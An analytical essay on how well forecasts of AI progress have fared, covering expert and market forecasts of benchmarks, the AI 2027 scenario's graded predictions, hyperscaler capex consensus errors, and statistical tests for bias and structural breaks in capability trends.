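Expert forecasts for a coding benchmark at the end of 2025 were much too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys for the Forecasting Research Institute, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their forecasts for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming tasks. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median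 expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards.

A reader pointed out that the test behind that jump had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while each of the previous leading models had solved one. The forecast of 14% meant about two. It was still too low, but three more correct answers than forecast do not prove that AI had gained five years on the experts' projection.

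The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows that the question also asked about 2027. A consistent forecaster could not have given a higher probability for 2027 than for 2030. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026) reported the announcement the next day.

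In a later survey, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and, measured in doublings, almost 90% of the way from the starting value to the experts' median.

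Prediction markets, where bets set the probability of each outcome, shifted just as sharply. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was 18.8% in December 2025, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought a year-end score between 60% and 70% was most likely and gave a 13% chance to a score of at least 80%. By mid-June, traders in a related Manifold market gave a 98.9% chance to a score of at least 80%.

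Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon looked too low even sooner. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for a possibly faster recent trend, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

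Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra had forecast 2.3 doublings for the year, and this one model apparently accounted for 1.3 of them. However, METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain over Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 3.8 doublings. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, relied more on the tasks themselves. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the new model had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR may be unable to confirm either forecast, because its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

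In August, Cotra also graded ten forecasts about specific tasks. She had given five of them about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of 2026, and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts two as clearly achieved: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem in that year's IMO. Cotra thought AI could probably also make a simple visual novel. She judged that one of the 20% forecasts, a publishable mathematics paper, had been met "in spirit", because AI had proved new results, though it might not have been able to write them up well. She thought AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

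From this, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone does not show that, because her probabilities add up to five successes by the end of the year, and there had been between two and four by mid-August, with about 60% of the period gone. The case for faster progress depends mainly on mathematics. Cotra added that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

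An interim record like this one also overrepresents forecasts that were too low. A year-end forecast is shown to be too low as soon as a score passes it, but one that is too high can't be shown wrong until the deadline, because a better model might still appear. Similarly, a solution to the Millennium Prize question in 2026 counts against the forecasters at once, while years without one would have counted in their favour only slowly. Some forecasts for 2026 may therefore still turn out to be too high, and a count taken before the end of December will miss them.

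### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that, overall, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

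That figure depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and compute. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group thought these measures gave too much weight to compute, which was mostly on pace and was the subject of seven predictions.

The categories also erred in different directions. The scenario forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. For time horizons, the result depended on which forecast the group graded. Progress was 66% as fast as in the group's originally published graph, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in its underlying model.

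The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, and much of that shortfall came from a revised starting point. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up more than its estimate of how fast the speed-up was growing. By August 2026 the group put the overall pace at roughly 70–90%. It had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so not all of the rise reflects faster progress.

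AI Futures Project staff were also too optimistic in the AI Digest survey, but only on some questions. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three who placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did better than most on Cybench, where progress was fast, and on public concern, where change was slow. Their worst results came from overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

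Other bold forecasts have a similar record. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched AI revenue of roughly $100 billion a year, and *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) found that revenue was still well below that in June 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, five of which had resolved by September. One of the five, which predicted IMO gold by 2025, was correct. The other four expected progress too soon, including claims that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme.

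### One run of misses or several

The table groups the main exercises by the direction of their errors.

| Exercise | Outcome above forecast | Close | Outcome below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Language, programming | | Games, robotics |
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Benchmarks | Economic indicators | Computing power, papers |
| Hypermind, for 2022 | MATH, MMLU, video | | Resistance to misleading images |
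| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Writing, answering questions | | |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, IMO gold | | |
| Hypermind, for 2023 | MMLU | MATH | |
| Steinhardt, for 2023 | | MATH, MMLU | |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |
| AI 2027, for 2025 | Revenue | Most compute | SWE-bench Verified, research speed-up |
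| Expert panel, for 2026 and later | LiveCodeBench Pro, Millennium Prize Problem | | |
| Cotra, for 2026 (so far) | Time horizon, mathematics | Video, logistics | |

The underestimates of capability fall mostly into two periods rather than one long run. In 2022 and early 2023, Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4 exceeded forecasts in several exercises at once, so those misses are closer to one surprise than to several. A second cluster began in late 2025, with rapid gains in coding and mathematics. In between, Steinhardt and Metaculus users forecast the 2023 benchmarks well, and the AI Digest respondents were close or too high on three of their five benchmarks.

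The direction of the errors is more consistent within particular quantities. Forecasters were usually too low on benchmarks where AI still scored poorly, such as MATH at 6.9%, Cybench at 35% and FrontierMath Tier 4 at 18.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which started above 70%, both the survey respondents and the AI Futures Project were too high. Scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the maximum. Forecasters may underestimate the steep part and expect it to last too long. But the people who forecast FrontierMath after o3 started from only 24% and were still too high, and it is easy to find a pattern in a handful of benchmarks after seeing the results. The idea needs testing on forecasts that have not yet resolved.

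Forecasts of AI's wider effects have not all missed in the same direction either. In 2025 the AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found a similar divide in its forecasts. The technical ones mostly held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

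The direction of the error also depends on who is forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest below the outcomes. AI experts were closer but still too low, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too high. Experts also came closer than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But the gap between the two groups may be closing. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters gave almost the same year-end time horizon as experts, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

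When forecasts are this far apart and outcomes keep falling between them, the cautious groups repeatedly underestimate progress and the bold groups repeatedly overestimate it. The same year of progress can therefore give superforecasters a reason to raise their next projection and the AI Futures Project a reason to lower its own.

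## Systematic bias and the record of compute and spending forecasts

Forecasts of AI spending have missed in one direction more regularly than forecasts of AI capability. Stock-market analysts estimate the annual capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. Their average estimate, or consensus, was much too low for 2024 and 2025 and will almost certainly be too low for 2026. Systematic bias is an obvious explanation for these misses, although an unbiased forecast can also be much too low.

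### Defining and testing bias

A forecast is biased if its expected error is not zero, given everything the forecaster knew at the time. If A is the outcome, P the forecast and I the information available, the bias is

E(A − P | I)

The average of past errors only estimates this number, because luck also affects that average. The average error also depends on the units. Suppose a forecaster's four-year projections are right on average when measured in doublings, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. In ordinary units, the outcomes will average about 9% above the projections, because an outcome one doubling above its projection raises the average more than an outcome one doubling below lowers it.

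Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out what became the standard test. It fits a straight line to pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

A = α + βP + v

Here v is the part of the outcome that the line doesn't explain. For good forecasts α is 0 and β is 1, and the test checks whether the data are compatible with both values. If β is 1 but α is positive, every forecast is too low by the same amount on average. If β is below 1, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, relative to the average error. Mincer and Zarnowitz call such forecasts inefficient.

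They applied the test to forecasts by American business economists in the 1950s and early 1960s. One set of consumer-spending forecasts averaged $287.6 billion, while actual spending averaged $296.4 billion, and this bias accounted for 76% of the mean squared error. Forecasts from the same source for companies' capital spending on plant and equipment averaged $32.0 billion, against an actual $32.6 billion. These forecasts had little bias, but their β was only 0.605, so they varied more than actual spending did.

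Those samples covered ten or eleven years. With fewer, the test can mislead badly. In the worked series, regressing the four outcomes on the four projections gives α = −0.1 and β = 1.34, and the joint test gives a 0.4% probability that chance alone would produce a result this extreme. The more careful calculation in the section on runs of misses gave 3%. The regression's probability is too low because it treats accumulating errors as independent. Regressing yearly growth on projected growth would avoid this, but projected growth is 1 every year, so the slope can't be estimated. The only test left is whether the average error differs from zero.

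Even when the errors are independent, the test rejects sound forecasts too often in short samples. A forecaster who learns from outcomes raises the next forecast after a positive surprise, so later forecasts depend on earlier errors. In a short sample, this dependence distorts the estimated slope.

### Capex forecasts for 2024 to 2026

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that hyperscalers' capex would grow by roughly 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In January, Fortune (2026) reported a similar estimate that capex over the previous 12 months had beaten the year-earlier consensus by 50 percentage points.

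The asset manager Vanguard puts spending at $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, with $777 billion expected for 2026. The table compares the consensus with two simple projections from these figures. For 2026, it uses the $527 billion consensus that Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025. Vanguard and Goldman Sachs may not count exactly the same companies.

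| Year | Growth in the consensus | Average growth since 2020 | Previous year's growth | Actual growth | Consensus error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 17% | −3% | 56% | +0.38 |
| 2025 | 20% | 26% | 56% | 73% | +0.52 |
| 2026 | 27% | 34% | 73% | 87% (expected) | +0.56 |

The 2024 miss does not look like bias. Spending had grown by an average of 17% a year since 2020 and had fallen slightly in 2023, so 20% was a reasonable forecast given what analysts knew. The case for bias starts in 2025, when the consensus was again about 20% after a year of 56% growth. Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend judging forecasters against an extrapolation of past data, since anyone can make one with little effort. Extrapolating the average growth rate since 2020 would have come closer than the consensus in both 2025 and 2026, though the forecasts would still have been far too low. Assuming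 the previous year's growth would repeat would have come closer still, but that method would have predicted a fall in 2024, so preferring it now relies on hindsight.

Three errors with the same sign are weak evidence of bias, but the size of these errors is harder to explain by chance. Yearly growth from 2021 to 2023 had a standard deviation of about 0.25 doublings, and the three errors average 0.49 doublings, or 3.4 standard errors from zero. However, three years of data give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The errors also share a cause, the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are weaker evidence of bias than three independent errors would be.

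Analysts were raising the 2026 estimate long before the year began. Barton's investor commentary, *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, put the consensus at $518 billion, up 65% from the start of 2025, which implies a starting figure of about $314 billion. Nguyen and Bary's *A $400 billion bonanza?* reported that analysts at Roth Capital Partners considered the August 2025 estimates conservative. The largest single jump came in early 2026. Longport's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak* says that analysts had added $127 billion since the fourth-quarter earnings season. The later figures come from Fortune (2026) and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

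| Date of estimate | Consensus for 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $314 billion | Barton (implied) |
| August 2025 | just over $400 billion, four companies | Nguyen and Bary |
| Before third-quarter results, 2025 | $465 billion | Goldman Sachs |
| December 2025 | $527 billion | Goldman Sachs |
| Early 2026 | $667 billion | Longport |
| July 2026 | $724 billion, four companies | Fortune |
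| August 2026 | $794 billion | Goldman Sachs |

The four companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Most wider counts add Oracle, which explains part of the difference between the July and August figures. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September and that in October they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a more recent consensus of about $1 trillion for 2026, but it probably covers more companies.

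### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Estimates for 2027 have risen even more. The Barron's article *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) found that by August analysts had raised their initial estimates for five companies by an average of 183%. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The average revision over the past decade was also upward, at 33%, so analysts may have tended to start too low even before AI spending took off. However, that decade includes some boom years, which will have raised the average.

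Investors became more nervous in the autumn, but spending forecasts rose. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The consensus forecast for the four companies' 2027 capex rose from nearly $950 billion in July to $1.04 trillion by 5 November, according to a note from the bank Jefferies summarised by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*).

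Forecasts reported later that month were also high. On 27 November, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reported that JPMorgan expected AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs still forecast $1.2 trillion for the hyperscalers, the same figure that *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026) had reported in September. The research firm Entext was more cautious, forecasting growth of about 25%. Jefferies noted that lenders were demanding more compensation for risk, and its strategist Christopher Wood thought the spending race might peak in 2026.

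Most of the caution concerns 2028 and later. In Vanguard's figures, the consensus rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. JPMorgan expects quarterly spending to be almost flat by early 2028, and the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% that year. By contrast, Apollo's consensus grows by an average of 19% a year to roughly $2 trillion by 2030, although its growth also slows sharply in 2027. A baseline from Goldman Sachs (2026), built on projections for the chipmaker Nvidia, rises every year from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

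### Why the consensus was too low

Analysts seem to have expected growth to return quickly to normal. If the 17% average of 2020 to 2023 was normal, the 2025 consensus implied that only a tenth of 2024's excess growth, measured in doublings, would continue, and the 2026 consensus implied that a fifth of 2025's would. Growth sped up both times. Quarterly forecasts show the same pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, capex was 75% higher than a year earlier, and analysts expected that rate to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 84% for the four largest companies.

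Forecasts made this summer again show growth slowing sharply. In July, UBS expected hyperscaler spending to grow 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026). Growth does have to slow eventually, since spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, but analysts have so far predicted the slowdown too early.

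Reliance on company guidance explains a smaller part of the error. Guidance is a company's own statement of what it expects to spend, and the $127 billion jump in early 2026 shows how closely analysts follow it. The January 2026 guidance was too low. It totalled about $640 billion for the four companies, including an estimate for Microsoft, and by October the midpoint was $730 billion, or 0.19 doublings higher. The December consensus was too low by about 0.56 doublings, so most of that error existed before the companies published their January figures. Guidance can also be too high. In October Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity late, and its quarterly capex came in below analysts' forecasts.

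Herding, in which analysts stay close to each other's estimates to avoid being wrong alone, could slow the response to new information. Masoni reports that investment funds' internal forecasts for 2027 were well above the analysts' published ones, which would be consistent with herding. But herding alone doesn't explain why the group started too low, and analysts who broke away from it were too low as well. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Tech*, had forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta substantially above the consensus, but all three companies issued guidance that was higher still. Chalfin and Pugh raised their estimate for the top five companies from about $620 billion in January to about $750 billion in February.

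Analysts may also have aimed low on purpose because overestimates hurt them more than underestimates. If a forecaster's penalty is c for each dollar of underestimate and d for each dollar of overestimate, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the c/(c + d) quantile of the outcome. With equal penalties, that is the median. To explain an average error of 0.49 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.25, analysts who knew the true median would have had to aim for about the 2.5th percentile. The penalty for overestimates would then have to be 39 times the penalty for underestimates, which is hard to believe because underestimates hurt their clients too. Barron's notes that Alphabet's shares fell 7% in July after it raised its planned spending.

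The forecasts therefore missed mostly because forecasters expected growth to return to normal, and cautious guidance added to the errors. The evidence for herding is indirect, and unequal penalties for forecasting too high and too low could explain only a small part of errors this large.

### Solar power and the difference between a scenario and a forecast

Energy analysts had a similar argument about solar power. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes long-range scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Through the 2010s, its central scenario repeatedly showed annual solar installations staying near their current level or growing slowly. They actually rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 300 in 2023. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra popularised a chart comparing successive editions with actual installations. Each edition's line is nearly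 flat and starts higher than the one before, while actual installations climb steeply past them. The consensus forecast for capex after 2027 also looks nearly flat.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario projected what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced. If governments then adopted stronger policies, the scenario's assumption no longer held, so a higher outcome was not a forecast error.

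This reply is fair for whatever part of the gap new policies caused. But the scenarios also relied on assumptions about how quickly solar panel prices would fall and how fast the industry could expand. One can test those assumptions by rerunning the model with the policies governments adopted and comparing the result with what was built. The reply also doesn't cover the IEA's ordinary forecasts. In December 2022, the IEA forecast 30% more growth in renewable capacity over five years than it had a year earlier, though it attributed much of the increase to the energy crisis and the policies that followed.

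Stock-market analysts can't use the IEA's defence, because they publish estimates of what companies will actually spend. Someone who extends a compute trend can use it only if they state the condition in advance, for example that spending keeps growing at 70% a year.

### Spending and training compute

Some projections of training compute have been too high. In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Extending that rate for five years gives about 65 times as much compute as the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. The Metaculus forecasts of computing power were also too high, while those in *AI 2027* were mostly on pace. The 2022 tournament participants underestimated the cost of the largest run.

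Recent projections are hard to grade. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives growth of fourfold to fivefold a year for leading language models but warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The two ends of that range differ by 0.32 doublings a year, about the average miss in the worked series, so a projection could be off by that much every year without anyone being able to show it.

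Higher spending also does not guarantee a larger training run, because some of the money goes to higher prices. In October the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of nine companies' capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would take the total above $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) attributes the increase to higher server prices, component shortages, and suppliers who demanded payment in advance. None of these increases the number of chips, and advance payments only make the spending happen earlier.

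Some capital spending has little to do with AI, and some AI investment is missing from the usual totals. Goldman Sachs estimated in August that the consensus figure of $794 billion for hyperscaler capital spending overstated AI investment in the United States by about $200 billion and understated the worldwide total by a similar amount.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Of these, 16 million were running by then if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Each developer divides its share among training, research and running models for customers.

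These shares can rise, which lets training compute grow faster than spending for a while. Hyperscalers' capex has been growing by about 70% a year. AI chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so 70% more spending buys roughly 2.2 times as much new compute (1.7 × 1.3). OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, partly because it took a larger share of the world's supply.

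Developers can't expand their compute faster than the world total indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everyone combined would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's, and fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year from a base of around $1 trillion.

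A second limit, on the length of training runs, may arrive sooner. The largest runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait and start with improved chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing made up for the lost growth, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. After three years, a projection that still assumed fivefold growth would be too high by a factor of 2.7. Developers could avoid the slowdown by increasing the number of chips used in each run faster than they do now.

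A forecaster could therefore be too low on capex and too high on training compute in the same year.

### Adding back the average error

Mincer and Zarnowitz describe a simple correction for a forecaster who is repeatedly too low: adding the average past error to each new forecast. They say this requires both the forecasting method and the process that produces the outcomes to stay basically the same.

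The correction can make the next forecast worse, because the average past error is only an estimate of the bias. If n independent errors have standard deviation s, their average has variance s²/n, and the correction adds that variance to the next forecast. Adding the full average therefore helps only if the true bias is larger than s/√n, which is 0.15 doublings a year in the worked series.

With few errors, it is safer to add only part of the average. This is called shrinkage. If forecasts of this kind typically have a bias of size τ, in either direction, the best share to add is

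w = n / (n + s²/τ²)

If τ is 0.15 in the worked series, w is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and the correction is half of 0.325. Growth becomes 1.16 doublings and the year-5 forecast 6.5, compared with 6.6 under the full correction. The correction averages the yearly errors, which are in the last column of that table. Averaging the accumulated errors instead would give 0.75, and adding this to the old line's value of 5 would give a forecast of 5.75, which implies that growth will drop to 0.45 doublings.

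The method would have worked twice on the capex consensus. The table's corrections are in doublings because the dollar errors grew along with spending. With s and τ both set to 0.25, the shrunk correction adds half of the one error known at the start of 2025 and two-thirds of the average of the two errors known at the start of 2026.

| Year | Consensus | Shrunk correction | Full correction | Outcome |
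|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $289 billion | $330 billion | $377 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $650 billion | $722 billion | $777 billion (expected) |

Shrinkage made the forecasts worse here because the misses were large and kept growing. A forecaster who had seen only one or two misses could not have known they would keep growing.

The correction looks much riskier for 2027. Adding the average error of 0.49 doublings to the consensus of $1.1 trillion gives $1.54 trillion, which would mean spending almost doubles in a year. It has not done that in any year since 2020. The shrunk correction gives $1.42 trillion, or growth of 83%. But the consensus already implies growth of about 42%, while the earlier forecasts implied 20% to 27%. Analysts seem to have corrected part of the error already, and adding the old average would correct that part twice.

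The correction also fails if the pattern of growth changes. If growth drops to 25% in 2027, as UBS expected in July, spending would reach about $970 billion. The unadjusted consensus would then be 0.18 doublings too high and the fully corrected forecast 0.67 doublings too high, a larger miss than any of the three that prompted the correction. Three low forecasts cannot show whether analysts persistently forecast too low or whether growth sped up for a few years and is about to slow.

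Even a well-measured correction applies only to the quantity it was measured on. Analysts' errors on capex are a reason to raise the next capex forecast. But adding the same 0.49 doublings to a fivefold training-compute trend would raise the projected growth to sevenfold, just as training runs approach the length at which developers may stop extending them.

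## Structural breaks in capability trends

The capex record could not show whether analysts were biased or spending had moved onto a faster trend. Measurements of AI capability offer a better chance of distinguishing the two, because there are many more of them and researchers have tested several series for a change in the growth rate. But it is easy to find a break that isn't there, and a new version of a benchmark can change the slope of a trend line even if AI is still improving at the same pace.

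### Comparing one line with two

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to the whole record, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the suspected break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Let S₁ be the sum of squared distances from the data to the single line and S₂ the same sum for the two lines. With n observations and k coefficients per line, the test statistic is

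F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)]

A large F is evidence for a break. The formula assumes that the distances from the line are independent. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, the data wander away from any fixed line and the test finds too many breaks. The forecaster should then test yearly growth instead of levels, with an average in place of each line.

Suppose that growth in the worked series averaged exactly 1 doubling a year over the ten years up to year 0. The average of 1.325 over the next four years is 1.8 standard errors higher, as calculated earlier for a growth rate estimated from ten yearly changes. With a known standard deviation, the test statistic is the square of this, 3.4, which is just below the 5% cut-off of 3.8. One more year of similar growth would push it above the cut-off.

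The 3.8 cut-off is only valid if the forecaster had a reason to suspect a break at year 0 before looking at the data. More often, someone notices a bend in a chart and tests for a break there, which amounts to trying every date and keeping the best result. In a long record without a break, the best result would pass the cut-off about a third of the time.

In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews worked out how much higher the cut-off should be. It is about 8.7 for a change in one coefficient when the search skips the first and last 15% of the record. In the worked series, growth after year 0 would have to average 1.52 doublings to reach that cut-off. If growth stayed at 1.325, the same comparison would take 29 years to reach 8.7, but five years to reach 3.8. Andrews derived these cut-offs for long records, so they are only approximate for a series this short.

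Skipping the ends of the record when searching for breaks is a serious limitation for forecasters, because it excludes the most recent data, where they most need to detect a break.

### The probability of a break

A forecaster who can't wait 29 years can calculate how probable a break is instead of testing for one. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a break afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

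where the likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the data are with the break as without it.

Suppose the forecaster gave a 10% chance beforehand that growth would rise to 1.4 doublings a year from year 1, and a 90% chance that it would stay at 1. The four steps were 1.3, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4. Their squared distances from 1 add up to 0.45, and their squared distances from 1.4 add up to 0.05. If the shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the likelihood ratio is

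e^((0.45 − 0.05)/(2 × 0.3²)) = 9.2

The odds beforehand were 1 to 9, so they are now about 1 to 1, and the probability of a break is 51%.

This calculation overstates the evidence for the break, because few forecasters name both the new growth rate and the date in advance. If the break was equally likely to come at the start of any of the four years, the likelihood ratio falls to 5.9, since a later break explains fewer of the high steps. If the date is fixed but the new rate follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, the ratio is only 2.9, because many of the rates in that distribution, including all those below 1, fit the data badly.

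| Probability of a break beforehand | Afterwards: rate and date named in advance | Afterwards: date unknown | Afterwards: rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 5% | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | 25% |
| 25% | 75% | 66% | 49% |
| 50% | 90% | 85% | 75% |

The starting probability of a break matters more than anything else in the table, and the best guide to it is how often similar trends have broken. If such trends have a 10% chance of breaking each year, the chance of at least one break in four years is 34%, and the worked series raises that to about 75% when the date of the break is unknown. If the yearly chance is 1%, the series raises the four-year probability from 4% to only 19%. AI capability indices go back only a few years, so reasonable people can disagree about the yearly chance by a factor of ten.

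### Running the method on earlier years

The 51% is really the probability that growth is now 1.4. The four steps would look the same if the method's forecasts had always been too low, so the forecaster also has to run the method on earlier years. A biased method would have forecast too low then too, while a sound one would have been accurate until the trend changed.

Suppose the method would also have projected growth of 1 for each of the ten years up to year 0. Its errors for those years should average about 0.325 if it has always been too low by that amount and about zero if it was sound, with a standard error of 0.09 either way. An average error of +0.05 would be 58 times as probable if the method was sound as if it was biased. With only two earlier years, the same average would be about twice as probable, which is very weak evidence that the method was sound.

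For a fair rerun, each forecast should use only the figures available at the time and the same rule for how much history to include. A growth rate estimated from the years being rerun will naturally fit them, so the fit is not evidence that the method works. Forecasts based on judgement can't be rerun honestly, so the forecaster needs an archive of what people actually predicted. Barron's drew on such an archive for its ten-year average of capex revisions, but the boom years would have to be removed from that average for it to be evidence about the method before the boom.

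### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test of AI capability trends so far. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them.

| Measure | What it covers | Earliest starting point for predictions | Acceleration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Dozens of benchmarks on one scale | June 2024 | Yes |
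| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several benchmarks, from school competitions to FrontierMath | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all others. A third was a line with at most one break, at a date selected by the software. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a curve that bends slightly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

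To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to an early part of the record, measured its errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on errors in the six months after each fitting period ended. Like Andrews's higher cut-off, this method, called expanding-window validation, helps guard against mistaking noise for a break. A curve with extra coefficients can always fit past noise better, but that doesn't help it predict new models.

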